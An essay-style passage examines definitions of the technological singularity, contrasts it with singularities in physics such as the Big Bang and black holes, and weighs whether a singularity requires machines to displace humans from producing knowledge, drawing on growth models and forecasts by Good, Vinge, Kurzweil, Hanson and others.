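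The term also has unhelpful associations. Walsh regrets that its links with life extension and transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology, have drawn attention away from whether machines could rapidly improve their own intelligence. Eden blames films such as *The Terminator* for making people think of hostile robots. Critics then attack that scenario, although most serious writers on the subject worry about machines that are indifferent to people rather than malevolent.

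But the replacement terms have also been used with overlapping and changing meanings, as AISafety.info admits, and they cover less. "Intelligence explosion" does not describe Hanson's jump in economic growth or a merger of humanity into a super-organism, and "hard takeoff" leaves out Kurzweil's gradual merger of people with machines. Comparing these forecasts requires a name for the whole group, and "singularity" is the one most of the forecasters chose.

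The term can be useful even to critics. Thorstad rejects the singularity hypothesis but keeps the name and spends a section making it precise, because he could not refute the hypothesis without first defining it.

People outside AI safety also continue to use the term, as Harillo Pla, Musk and Altman all did in 2026, so researchers who avoid it still have to work out what others mean by it. Transpolitica addresses this by giving its own definition before discussing anyone else's. Readers may still have other meanings in mind, but they can check whether a later claim about the singularity uses that definition.

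## How a technological singularity differs from the Big Bang and black holes

Vinge's comparison with a black hole and Musk's talk of an event horizon both borrow from physics, where "singularity" has a narrower meaning. The strength of the comparison depends on what physicists have shown about the Big Bang and black holes, and they have shown less than popular accounts suggest.

### The Big Bang

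"Big Bang" can mean the hot, dense state from which the universe has been expanding for nearly 14 billion years. The evidence for this is very strong. The term can also mean the singularity that appears when physicists run the equations of the expansion back to its start.

In the early universe, nearly all the energy was in radiation. When every distance in such a universe doubles, the radiation spreads through eight times the volume, and each particle of light also loses half its energy because its wavelength doubles. The density therefore falls sixteenfold. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the rate of expansion at this stage is proportional to the square root of the density. Together these give

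ρ' = −bρ^(3/2)

Here ρ (rho) is the density, ρ' is how fast it changes, and b is a constant. Solving the equation shows that density varies as 1/t², where t is the time since the start, so halving the time quadruples the density. The formula gives about 450 kilograms per cubic centimetre at one second, 1,800 at half a second, and 45,000 at a tenth of a second. At t = 0 the formula divides by zero and gives no value.

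Reversing time removes the minus sign and turns this into Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge, X' = gX^φ, with φ = 1.5. The Big Bang therefore has the mathematical form of hyperbolic rather than exponential growth, except that its infinite value lies in the past.

The formula may not hold all the way back to time zero. Many cosmologists think a burst of much faster expansion, called inflation, came before the radiation-filled stage. They also expect quantum effects on gravity, which general relativity leaves out, at times earlier than about 10⁻⁴³ seconds.

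### What the singularity theorems prove

Early cosmologists had another reason to distrust the zero volume in their models. The models spread matter perfectly evenly, which might make their picture of a collapse misleading. Balls rolled exactly towards a common centre all collide there, but they miss each other if the aim is slightly off. *Penrose's 1965 singularity theorem* (Landsman, 2022) describes a 1932 calculation by Richard Tolman and Morgan Ward in which certain universes begin with zero volume and later collapse again. Tolman and Ward believed in repeated expansions, collapses and bounces, and did not conclude that the universe had a beginning. Georges Lemaître, a pioneer of the expanding universe, wrote in 1933 that matter had to find "a way of avoiding the vanishing of its volume".

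In 1965 Roger Penrose proved a theorem about collapsing stars, which showed that the problem does not depend on perfect symmetry. If every point on a sphere gives off a flash of light, normally one shell of light spreads outwards and another shrinks inwards. If gravity is strong enough, both shells shrink, and the sphere is called a trapped surface. Penrose assumed that a trapped surface has formed and that gravity never pushes light rays apart. He also assumed, roughly, that space is infinite and that its state at one moment determines everything before and after.

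The proof is by contradiction. If every light ray could continue forever, gravity would focus the rays leaving the trapped surface, and the boundary of the region they could reach would close up and be finite. But under Penrose's assumptions, this boundary would also have to match all of infinite space point for point, which a finite boundary cannot do. At least one light ray must therefore end.

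Stephen Hawking soon applied similar reasoning to the whole universe. If the universe is expanding everywhere and gravity always attracts, paths traced into the past must end after a finite time. The assumption about gravity is now doubtful, because gravity would have been repulsive during inflation. Hawking's result therefore doesn't prove that the universe began with a singularity.

Both theorems are about paths that end, rather than quantities that become infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) gives the most widely accepted definition of this kind. Roughly, a spacetime is singular if it contains a path of finite length that cannot continue, even after physicists extend their model of the spacetime as far as possible. This last condition excludes paths that end only because the model leaves out part of the spacetime, just as a line on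 a sheet of paper stops at a hole but continues once the missing piece is put back. The definition also needs a special measure of length, because even in ordinary flat spacetime, a rocket that accelerated without limit could reach the end of its path in a finite time by its own clock.

Someone who followed an incomplete path would, in the encyclopedia's phrase, "run out of world". This doesn't happen at any location, because location depends on a geometry that has broken down. Some philosophers and physicists therefore prefer to speak of singular spacetimes rather than singularities, and people call a singularity a "point" only for convenience.

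Landsman stresses that Penrose's theorem does not prove that anything becomes infinite, or even that a black hole forms. Penrose knew this and later proposed two conjectures, known as cosmic censorship, to fill the gaps. The citation for his half of the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics nevertheless credited him with discovering that black hole formation is "a robust prediction" of general relativity.

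Many physicists see singularities as a sign that general relativity breaks down in extreme conditions. They expect a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics to give finite values instead. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, welcome singularities as possible new phenomena. Physicists have no established quantum theory of gravity, so the expectation of finite values rests partly on precedent.

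The astrophysicist Piet Hut gives one such precedent in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017). Physicists at first pictured electrons orbiting the nucleus of an atom as planets orbit the Sun. But an orbiting electron should give off radiation and lose energy, so it would crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, and the attraction between them would become infinite. Atoms do not collapse, and quantum theory eventually explained why.

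### Singularities and event horizons

Nothing becomes infinite at a black hole's event horizon, the boundary beyond which not even light can escape. An astronaut could cross the horizon of a very large black hole without noticing. The astronaut's path through spacetime would end only later, at the singularity.

Physicists once confused the event horizon with a singularity, as Musk does, and took decades to understand the difference. In the first exact description of gravity around a spherical mass, from 1916, the equations break down at a certain radius, now known to be the event horizon. Landsman recounts that leading experts, including Einstein, took this for a singularity. The problem came from the coordinates, much as lines of longitude all meet at the North Pole although the ground there is ordinary. Lemaître realized this in 1933, but few people knew his work, and the modern view of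 the horizon as a one-way membrane dates from 1958.

Definitions based on loss of control are analogous to a black hole's event horizon, because both involve a point of no return. Altman's claim that people are past the event horizon uses the same analogy. The definition in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time is analogous to the singularity itself.

Despite its name, the prediction horizon resembles a black hole's singularity more than its event horizon. No signal can leave a black hole, but physicists can use general relativity to calculate what happens to someone who falls in, until that person gets close to the singularity, where the theory stops giving answers. A barrier to signals from the future would not make the future harder to predict, because people never receive such signals. Vinge's 1983 image of knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole therefore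 suits his idea better than an event horizon would.

In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil compares the singularity to a black hole's event horizon. He asks how people whose brains perform at most 10¹⁹ calculations a second could imagine what a civilization capable of 10⁶⁰ will think and do in 2099. He answers that physicists have learned about black holes without entering one, and argues that people can likewise have meaningful insights into the singularity. His description of a horizon is fair, but it undermines the idea that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable.

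Good's intelligence explosion requires neither an infinite quantity nor a point of no return. Jeff Hawkins, a founder of Palm Computing, objected to the word "singularity" for a similar reason in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report. He said that at a singularity some value goes to infinity and physical laws no longer apply. He expected machines to become more intelligent than humans, possibly quickly, but without runaway growth.

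Kurzweil replies that singularities in physics are not infinite either, because quantum mechanics rules out infinite values. He treats as established what many physicists only expect. He also suggests that a civilization able to colonize other universes could eventually exceed any finite level of intelligence, which he says is exactly what singularities in mathematics do. But a bank balance that earned 2% a year forever would also eventually exceed any finite level, without having a finite-time singularity.

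### Comparing the cases

The table compares the natural cases, as general relativity describes them, with the technological one.

| | Big Bang | Black hole | Technological singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes infinite | Density, in the simplest models | Curvature of spacetime, in the simplest models | Nothing, under most definitions |
| Before and after | An after but no before | A before but no after, for anyone who falls in | Both |
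| Agents or artefacts | None | None needed | Always |
| Reference to human knowers | None | None | Only in some definitions |

*The Advent of Technological Singularity* proposes a single definition for black holes, the Big Bang and the arrival of AGI, among other examples: a singularity is a unique, disruptive event with deep and irreversible implications. But black holes are not unique, since this galaxy alone contains many millions of them, and the Big Bang had nothing to disrupt if nothing existed before it.

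A technological singularity has a history before it, and most writers expect someone or something to carry on after it. It may also last a long time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in IEEE Spectrum's report that he did not expect a sudden technological "big bang" and that the singularity would be "a period, not an event". Even if technology grows hyperbolically, the growth equation would fail before the date when it predicts infinite growth, and history would go on. In general relativity, the history of someone inside a black hole ends at the singularity.

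The last row depends on the definition. A prediction horizon exists only relative to people trying to foresee events. Definitions based on superintelligence also refer to humans, but only as a standard of comparison. Hanson's definition refers to earlier trends and could in principle apply to a planet nobody was studying.

An event could be both a natural and a technological singularity, as in the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory. The theory predicts that the universe will collapse and that the amount of information in it will become infinite at the final singularity. The collapse would take a finite time by an ordinary clock. But if thought sped up quickly enough, infinitely many thoughts would fit into that time, much as Yudkowsky's infinitely many doublings of computing speed fit into four years. The thinkers would never experience the end, and no time would follow it. Sandberg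 remarks that few people, if any, believe in infinite progress, and mentions Tipler's theory as a possible exception.

### One transition among many

Chaisson places the technological singularity in a series of turning points that runs from the Big Bang to humankind. He measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system each second. A 50-kilogram person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses about 100 joules (a billion ergs) per second, or about 20,000 ergs per gram per second.

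Chaisson puts stars and galaxies between about 0.001 and 100 on this scale, plants and animals between 1,000 and 100,000, and modern jet aircraft at about 30 million. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, Chaisson (2014) adds figures for human societies, which include the fuel people use as well as their food:

| Society | Energy rate density (ergs per gram per second) |
|---|---|
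| Hunter-gatherers | 40,000 |
| Farmers | 100,000 |
| Early industrial societies | 300,000 |
| Developed countries today | 2 million |

These figures support his claim that technology continues a much older rise in complexity, but they do not show which steps should be called singularities. Energy rate density increased only by a factor of two and a half in the move from hunting to farming, and it tripled in the move to industry. The same transitions look much larger in Hanson's figures, where economic growth became about 250 times as fast with farming and about 60 times as fast with industry.

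The measure also seems poorly suited to measuring intelligence. By this measure, a jet aircraft is about 300 times as complex as the highest-scoring animals. A computer that did the same thinking as an older one of the same weight but used half the energy would score half as high. An intelligence explosion that depended on more efficient machines could therefore look like a decline in complexity.

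Energy use cannot grow without limit on Earth either. Chaisson calculates that if it keeps growing by 2% a year, waste heat will warm the planet's surface by 3°C in about 280 years, even without greenhouse gases.

Chaisson's series starts with the Big Bang, but he explicitly sets aside the technical sense of "singularity", in which densities approach infinity. He doesn't claim that the technological singularity and the Big Bang singularity are the same kind of thing.

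The main text of Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum does not support counting the Big Bang as one of his singularities, although the 2023 article that proposed abandoning the concept lists it first among the earlier singularities it attributes to him. Hanson applies the word to the switches from one era of growth to a faster one, and the earliest era he suggests begins "shortly after the big bang". His five eras have four switches between them, and he says that the next singularity would be "at least the third one, and perhaps the fifth". If he were counting the Big Bang, it would be the sixth.

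Hanson's earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), starts the sequence even later, with the growth of animal brains about 550 million years ago. When fitted to the history of world output, a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2004 has an average error of 10%, while a combination of three exponentials has an error of 1.7%. In the model he prefers, nothing becomes infinite. The Big Bang would not meet his definition of a singularity as a departure from earlier trends, because it had no earlier trends to depart from.

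The 2023 article's objection that a plainer phrase would do as well is overstated in Hanson's case. His definition excludes the Big Bang, and he says that fire, writing and computers were much less important than the innovations behind his switches. The objection is stronger against Chaisson, who could say "milestone" throughout without changing his argument, though "singularity" still helps him make the point that the next transition is not special.

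### Singularities as signs of missing knowledge

Hut draws on the history of physics to reject technological singularities. He argues that when a prediction leads to division by zero, new laws or regularities are sure to take over. In his view, a singularity is a hint that some knowledge is missing, and "it doesn't tell us anything more than that".

The examples from physics show that a predicted singularity may still point to a real, extreme change. The predicted collapse of the atom does not happen, but massive stars do collapse, and astronomers have observed black holes. According to Landsman, even a neutron star, the densest kind of dead star short of a black hole, cannot exceed about 2.3 times the mass of the Sun. The equations of general relativity were right about the collapse of massive stars, even if they are wrong about what lies at the centre.

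Growth equations could fail in either way. The 1960 population curve turned out like the atom, because growth slowed long before the date when the curve became infinite. Self-improving AI might instead become vastly more capable before its growth slowed. Division by zero does not show which will happen, so Hut's argument counts against infinite progress but not against a finite intelligence explosion.

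His own example from technology, Moore's law, is exponential and never leads to division by zero. He is right that people should not extend such trends indefinitely, but that is ordinary caution about forecasting, unrelated to singularities.

If Hut is right about physics, though, natural singularities also depend on human knowledge. If physicists found a better theory, they would no longer speak of a singularity inside a black hole, although the black hole itself would not have changed. A singularity in this sense resembles a prediction horizon, but physicists hope to fill the gap in their theory themselves, whereas Vinge thought that people with merely human intelligence would be unable to understand what lay ahead.

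### Displacement as the distinguishing mark

The displacement condition is a simple way to distinguish natural singularities from technological ones. Nobody was producing knowledge at the Big Bang, so nobody could be displaced. Black holes form today while astronomers keep working. A physicist who fell into one might keep making measurements for a while but could never share the results, and sharing results is part of producing knowledge. The physicist would still not have been displaced, because nothing would have taken over the work.

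Requiring that humans be displaced from producing knowledge distinguishes a technological singularity from the Big Bang and black holes, but many other conditions would do the same. For example, defining a technological singularity as the moment when machines surpass the best human chess player would also exclude every natural singularity, and it would mean that the technological one happened around 1997. The fact that natural singularities do not involve displacement therefore does not show that every technological singularity must.

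A more obvious difference is the cause. Technology would cause what Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each describe, but it did not cause the Big Bang or any known black hole. This distinction also holds for a singularity involving amplified humans, whether or not they still count as human.

Defining a technological singularity as any singularity caused by technology would include some that are purely physical. If engineers compressed matter until it became a black hole, technology would have caused a singularity, but only of the kind that physicists study. Requiring that humans be displaced from producing knowledge correctly excludes this case, because making a black hole would not take research away from people. Even if the black hole swallowed the Earth, human research would end without anything replacing it.

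The technology test is easy to fix by requiring the singularity to be a change in technology or society, not in spacetime. This excludes the artificial black hole and also makes sense of Tipler's theory, in which the collapse of the universe is a natural singularity and the growth of information is a technological one.

The displacement condition also needs revision. If machines on another planet took over all research from the beings who built them, no humans would be displaced, so this would not count as a technological singularity, even if the same events on Earth would. Defenders of the condition could replace "humans" with "the beings who built the technology".

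With these repairs, both the technology test and the displacement condition distinguish a technological singularity from the Big Bang and black holes. The technology test does so without assuming anything about who does research, so these comparisons are no reason to prefer the displacement condition. Changes such as the Industrial Revolution pass the technology test but do not meet the displacement condition.

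## Whether humans must be displaced from producing knowledge

The argument that a singularity requires displacing humans from producing knowledge has to rest on how research works and what would slow it down. According to *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce already wondered in the nineteenth century how much of the work of producing knowledge machines could do and how much people should keep.

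### Who comes closest to stating the condition

Growiec and Prettner (2026) come closest to requiring that humans be displaced from producing knowledge. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they describe the technological singularity as a state in which "human input will no longer be needed" to sustain the economy and civilization. It would begin once AI could do every economically valuable task, including research, better than people. They later argue that keeping slow human decision-making in the loop would "preclude technological singularity", so humans would have to be removed from the loop for a singularity to occur.

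By Growiec and Prettner's definition, people only have to be unnecessary, whereas their remark about decision-making implies that people must actually step back. As an analogy, if a factory can run without its owner, the owner can still visit without slowing it down. The factory slows down only if the owner has to approve every order.

Both statements are also broader than the displacement condition, because they cover all human input and not just research. Growiec and Prettner expect an automated economy to grow mostly by accumulating computers and robots, rather than through new knowledge. Output would grow by perhaps 20% to 30% a year, doubling roughly every three or four years. Machines would displace people from research only as part of displacing them from all other work.

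Other writers hint that humans must be displaced. Klainerman calls the prospect of machines taking over invention "central to the singularity scenario", but does not say that every singularity requires it. In a blog post, blakeelias doubts that the singularity can mean losing control of technology, since arguably nobody controls it now, and asks whether people mean a point at which humans are "no longer necessary for technology to evolve". Technology still needs people, because if everyone disappeared, data centres would rust and driverless cars would run out of charge.

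In *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, July 2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argued that every improvement to an AI system was still part of a "human-initiated training or engineering loop", and they treated this as evidence that no singularity had begun. But their definition mentions only machines that improve themselves and exceed human intelligence. It would still apply if such machines existed and chemists and historians kept working as before.

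None of these writers defines the singularity as requiring that humans be displaced specifically from producing knowledge. That condition is an interpretation of their definitions, so quoting them isn't enough to defend it.

### Stages of research and grades of displacement

Producing knowledge involves several kinds of work. In a search for a new antibiotic, for example, someone has to decide that resistant infections deserve the effort, think of a compound that might kill the bacteria, and test it. Someone also has to check the results for mistakes, understand why the compound works, and pass the findings on.

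Machines can take over one stage of research while people do the others. The AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But people chose the problem, and laboratories still have to measure properties the predictions leave out.

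The displacement condition therefore has to specify which stages of producing knowledge people must lose. If any one stage were enough, pocket calculators would have met the condition when they took over arithmetic. Requiring the loss of every stage would exclude a world in which machines did everything except choose a few of the questions. People may well keep a role longest at the beginning and end of the process. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) reported that humans in AI research "still select research goals, validate results" and oversee the computing infrastructure. Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, expects people's involvement in producing knowledge to shrink towards setting goals and problems.

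Displacement also comes in grades:

| Grade | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible share | People supply a tiny fraction of the effort | A few technicians assist thousands of AI researchers |
| Not needed | Research would continue about as fast without people | Amateurs do science for pleasure, and nothing depends on it |
| No part | People do no research at all | Machines staff every laboratory, and there are no amateurs |
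| Unable to follow | People could not understand the results, even with time and help | Physicists cannot grasp a theory that machines use every day |

These grades do not run in order from weakest to strongest, so an argument for one is not automatically an argument for another. Technicians who mix chemicals on a machine's instructions may supply a negligible share of the effort and understand none of the results, but research would stop without them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a stage like this, in which people run experiments, "perhaps managed by AI scientists", until robots can replace them. Amateurs, by contrast, take part in research that doesn't need them, and may understand all of it.

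Where the displacement happens also matters. Sandberg notes that a singularity could be local, with one small group's capabilities growing rapidly, or involve the whole economy. For example, one company's AI could take over all of its research while every university continued as usual.

### How people could hold back a singularity

The main argument that humans must be displaced is that they are slow. Ord showed that a feedback loop can't produce infinite growth by a finite date if every cycle takes at least some minimum time. He doesn't apply this to people, but a step that requires human thought would set such a minimum.

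Suppose an AI system takes 50 weeks to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the last. Left alone, the systems would produce infinitely many generations in 100 weeks. But if people spend two weeks checking each new system before it starts work, no year can contain more than 26 generations, and growth stays finite.

A human step of fixed length rules out infinite growth but not an intelligence explosion. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence increases about twelvefold in 26 generations. Chalmers's example of superintelligence, a hundred times human intelligence, takes 49 generations at this rate. Machines that start at the human level would reach it in less than four years, with people checking every generation.

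The argument is stronger if more intelligent machines produce work that is harder to check. Suppose checking takes two weeks at first and the time rises in proportion to the machines' intelligence. Each round brings 10% more intelligence but takes about 10% longer than the last, so progress approaches a straight line. The same 49 generations would take more than forty years. Machines could shorten this by explaining their designs or proving that they work, but they would then take over part of the checking.

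Dolgonosov makes a related point. He warns that AI could generate many hypotheses in a short time while people spent years working out which of them would not lead to disaster. His equation for the rate of knowledge production, v, treats this as one of several burdens:

v' = av²(1 − bv) − cv

Here a is how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the production of more, b represents limits on resources and the environment, and c covers losses such as the effort of filtering out false results. Without b and c, the rate would grow hyperbolically. If c is greater than a/(4b), the rate falls to zero from any starting value, so a flood of results that nobody could check might stop knowledge from growing. But the equation is the same whoever produces the knowledge, and Dolgonosov assumes that people still play some part in producing it.

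Stages other than checking may also have to wait for people. Klainerman argues that great changes in science don't come from working faster within an existing framework. He asks what objective people could have given an AI system that would have led it to calculus or the theory of evolution. If he is right that an explosion needs new concepts, it would have to wait for people until machines could form those concepts themselves. This supports the view that people must be displaced from forming ideas, but they could still choose the questions.

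### How small the human share would become

Human researchers are also too few. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the growth in their effective number at no more than 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by how many remote human researchers would be needed to match it. On the trends they described in 2025, it would grow at least 25-fold a year, because models became about ten times cheaper to run each year and the computing power available to run them grew about 2.5-fold. Their conservative scenario for the decade after AI matches human effort assumes fivefold growth instead. The human share then falls as follows:

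| Years after AI effort equals human effort | Human share if AI effort grows 5-fold a year | Human share if it grows 25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.00001% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in total research effort. If the number of human researchers grew by 4% a year, it would rise by only about half in that decade. Even if people supplied all the effort at the start, they would supply about 0.25% of it at the end. If people always had to supply a tenth of the effort, total effort could grow no faster than human effort and would take about 18 years to double.

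This is good evidence that very fast growth in research effort would leave ordinary people with a negligible share of it. Whether research would still need them depends on how human and machine effort combine. Growiec and Prettner describe this in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table below gives three illustrative cases in which human effort stays at 1 while machine effort, M, increases:

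| Machine effort (M) | Hard to replace people: 2/(1/M + 1) | In between: √M | Easy to replace people: M + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 10,001 |

If people are hard to replace, adding machines can never more than double research. If they are easy to replace, research barely slows without them. In the middle column, the formula takes the square root of human effort multiplied by machine effort, so research stops without people but can grow without limit as machines are added to their work. People can therefore be essential without holding research back, and the argument from speed works only if they are hard to replace, as in the left-hand column.

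Vinge's comparison between human thought and natural selection also suggests a negligible human share of knowledge production. Bacteria still evolve resistance to drugs, but people now find many solutions that natural selection would have taken ages to reach. If superhuman minds overtook human research in the same way, people would not have to stop doing research.

### Whether people can follow what they produce

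Another argument for the condition is that people can at least partly follow the ideas they produce, so if nobody can follow events any more, something else must be producing the ideas.

This suits Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would make progress less understandable. It doesn't suit a definition based on a prediction horizon, because people can understand a discovery they couldn't have foreseen. Predicting a new theory in detail would more or less require discovering it. Science done entirely by people could therefore be just as unpredictable.

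Thousands of specialists could each contribute to a project and understand their own part of it while nobody understands the whole. The argument therefore shows, at most, that a change nobody could even partly follow would require machines to take over forming ideas.

### Cases in which people still do research

Kremer's model reaches a singularity with people having all the ideas, but it isn't a clear counterexample to the claim that humans must be displaced, because people can't have children fast enough to follow its equation to the end. If 4% a year is about as fast as a human population can grow, a world of ordinary people would leave the model's curve 25 years before the singularity.

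Sandberg describes an extension of the model that avoids this problem because the number of people never has to change. In simplified form, technology A improves at the rate

A' = cK^β L^γ A^θ

K is equipment, L is the number of people, and c is a constant. Better technology raises output, and people invest part of the output in more equipment. If β + θ is greater than 1, technology can become infinite at a finite date even with a fixed population. For example, if β and θ are both 0.6, doubling both equipment and technology makes technology improve about 2.3 times as fast. If there are no people, L is zero and technology does not improve.

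The equation therefore produces a singularity, at least in the mathematical sense, that needs people throughout. A defender of the condition that humans must be displaced can reply that the equation omits the time people need to think. Shortly before the date when the curve reaches infinity, the same scientists would have to make good use of equipment that kept doubling within minutes. This is a fair objection to the last part of the curve, but technology could advance a long way before then.

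In Ord's account of how an explosion might unfold, human research gives steady exponential growth at first. As AI does more of the work, each round takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once AI has taken over completely, growth may settle into a steady but much faster exponential before eventually levelling off. A definition of the singularity as accelerating growth would therefore have to require that displacement be under way, not that it be complete.

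People also use "singularity" for a time when humans are still doing research, as Altman and Musk did in 2026. According to Axios, Musk's reason was that AI was "already superhuman at many things". *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* defines the singularity as a period of greatly accelerated technological advances that transforms the human condition within a lifetime, without specifying who makes the advances. Usage like this is weak evidence, especially since Altman's use of the word has varied, but it shows that not everyone takes the singularity to require displacing humans from producing knowledge.

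The blog post by blakeelias describes a future in which people remain necessary but have little control. It compares them to gut bacteria, which influence a person's mood and appetite without running that person's life, and which the person would struggle to survive without. The post suggests that technology might become a super-organism that depends on people in the same way, and calls this one possible outcome of a singularity. People's part in research could then be small but indispensable, so their displacement might reach the grade of negligible share but not the grade of being unnecessary.

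### Whether amplified people still count as human

Intelligence amplification is a more serious challenge to the condition. Kurzweil still counts people who have merged with machines as human, but Eden calls similar people, with unlimited memories and ever faster recall, "posthuman." That word suggests a way to defend the condition, since humans would still lose their place in research if amplified people were no longer human.

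The reply is somewhat persuasive. Eden cites Sandberg's remark that a tiny improvement in problem-solving and cooperation was enough for humans to leave the other apes far behind. If such a small change mattered so much, a far larger one might create a new kind of being.

Whether humans must be displaced depends on what makes someone human. If it is descent, people with edited genes or brain implants are as human as anyone else. If it is being the same person as before, a scientist who adds a little machine memory each year remains human. In the earlier example of a merged mind, the machine part overtakes the brain within seven years, but it would be strange to say that a physicist stopped being human at that point.

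Amplified people clearly fall outside the word "human" only if being human requires roughly ordinary ability. Under that definition, humans would be displaced if superhuman minds took over research, even if those minds belonged to the same scientists as before. This keeps displacement as a condition of the singularity only by redefining "human".

A more useful repair is to replace "humans" with "people without amplified minds". The condition would then be substantive, and it would probably hold in Kurzweil's forecast, where people who refuse to merge with machines could contribute very little. But it would fail if everyone accepted amplification. Suppose every scientist took the same safe drug one night and woke up able to do a year's research in an hour, including finding better versions of the drug. Nobody would lose a job or stop understanding their own field. Eden's formula would apply,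 but the same people would still be producing knowledge.

Defenders could still coherently say that amplified thinking had displaced unaided human thinking, even if no person had been displaced. But writing and computers have already displaced unaided thinking from most research, so defenders would have to explain how much help counts as displacement.

Growiec and Prettner's work suggests another reply. They expect AI to outgrow even people whose minds technology has augmented, because software is easy to copy and can run on all the available hardware, whereas each person has only one brain. This may well happen, but it is a forecast, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be possible.

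Defenders can define "technological singularity" to cover only machine minds, but the definition would then exclude the people taking the drug, even though they would be living through something very much like a singularity.

### Displacement without a singularity

Machines could also take over research without causing anything dramatic. In the earlier example of what Sandberg calls linear takeover, machines improve from zero at a constant rate and match people after a century. If research output is proportional to researchers' intelligence, and machines replace people as soon as they are equally good, output then takes another century to double, growing about 0.7% a year. The number of human researchers has been growing several times faster.

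People might no longer take part in research by the end of those two centuries, even though nothing had accelerated. A linear takeover would still be a singularity if the term means the emergence of superintelligence, but not under Kurzweil's or Hanson's definition. Sandberg quotes Vinge's joke that computers will one day be as smart as humans, "but only briefly", but in this example machines stay within 10% of the human level for twenty years.

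Automated science could also be slow under human direction. Suppose a committee of people chose the world's research questions every January and machines did everything else. The machines would think quickly, but they would have to wait for telescopes, particle accelerators and clinical trials that take as long as they do now. Knowledge might grow no faster than it does today, even though people would contribute a negligible share of the effort. Removing the committee would end people's last role in research without speeding it up.

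MacAskill and Moorhouse think that delays of this kind would not prevent a century of progress in a decade. Simulations could replace some experiments, machines could design the others extremely well, and fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics, could advance quickly. But they acknowledge that the result depends on how much research can happen in parallel. In one model they discuss, extra researchers soon run out of useful work that can be done in parallel, so a ten-million-fold increase in research effort speeds up technological progress only about thirteenfold, before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

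These cases show that displacing humans isn't enough to define a singularity, though it could still be necessary for one. Growiec and Prettner's own definition has a similar weakness. An economy that ran without people would meet it even without growing, although they expect growth to be fast.

### What each definition implies

The table gives the grade of displacement that each definition implies, excluding any further forecasts by the people who use it. Most definitions imply none. The rest either concern machines specifically or compare superhuman minds with unamplified people.

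| Definition of the singularity | Displacement it implies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Chalmers) | Not needed to design machines | Machines become better designers than people, whether or not people carry on |
| Machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time | No part in the later rounds of design | A human step with a minimum length would keep growth finite |
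| An economy and civilization that need no human input (Growiec and Prettner) | Not needed | The definition covers every kind of human input |
| Arrival of superhuman minds (Vinge) | Partly unable to follow, for people without amplified minds | Progress becomes less understandable to them, but amplified people could do the research |
| Emergence of superintelligence (Singularity Institute) | None | A superhuman machine could exist without taking over research |
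| Prediction horizon | None | People can make discoveries that they could not foresee |
| Loss of control | None | A system can depend on people who do not control it |
| Very fast technological change (Kurzweil in 2005) | None | People who have merged with machines could do the research |
| Jump in economic growth (Hanson) | None | People did the inventing in the Industrial Revolution |
| Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence (Eden) | None | The superintelligent minds could be amplified people |
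| Human-level AI, copied and made visible (*The Advent of Technological Singularity*) | None | The copies could work alongside people |
| Humanity merges into a super-organism (Turchin, Heylighen) | None | People could do research as parts of it |
| Inflection point (Modis) | None | The definition concerns only the pace of change |

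## What counts as producing knowledge

How easily machines could meet the displacement condition depends on whether knowledge requires human understanding. Suppose an AI system proves a theorem and a computer program checks every step, but nobody ever works out why the theorem is true. The machines have produced knowledge if a checked proof is enough, but only the material for it if a person must also understand why the theorem is true.

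Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge requires a knower. On the traditional account, knowledge is at least a true and justified belief, so somebody has to hold the belief. Karl Popper argued in *Objective Knowledge* (1972) that a book can contain knowledge that nobody has. He imagined a computer printing volumes of logarithms and said that each figure was knowledge even if nobody ever looked at it. An intermediate position is that knowledge requires understanding, but a machine could supply it.

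| What knowledge requires | Is an unread, computer-checked proof knowledge? | How much of the work could machines take over? |
|---|---|---|
| A checked result | Yes | All of it |
| Understanding by a person or a machine | Only if a machine understands it | All of it, if machines can understand |
| Understanding by a person | No | All of it except the understanding |

Even if knowledge requires human understanding, people might have little to do with producing it. A student who learns calculus from a textbook understands it but did not help discover it. If AI systems discovered and taught every new result, everyone would be in the student's position.

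Requiring human understanding would rule out an explosion of knowledge among people of ordinary ability, however much machines discovered, because people would still limit how fast knowledge grows. Suppose machines prove 1,000 important theorems a year and mathematicians can absorb 100 of them. Knowledge grows by 1,000 theorems a year if a checked proof is enough, but by only 100 if a person has to understand each one. In the second case, faster machines only add to the backlog of theorems that nobody has understood.

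### Hybrid and automated science

The philosopher Paul Humphreys distinguished two ways in which science could use computers: a hybrid scenario, in which people and computers share the work, and an automated scenario, in which computers do all of it. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), he explains that the difference matters because methods and results have to suit human abilities while people take part, but machines working alone could ignore those abilities.

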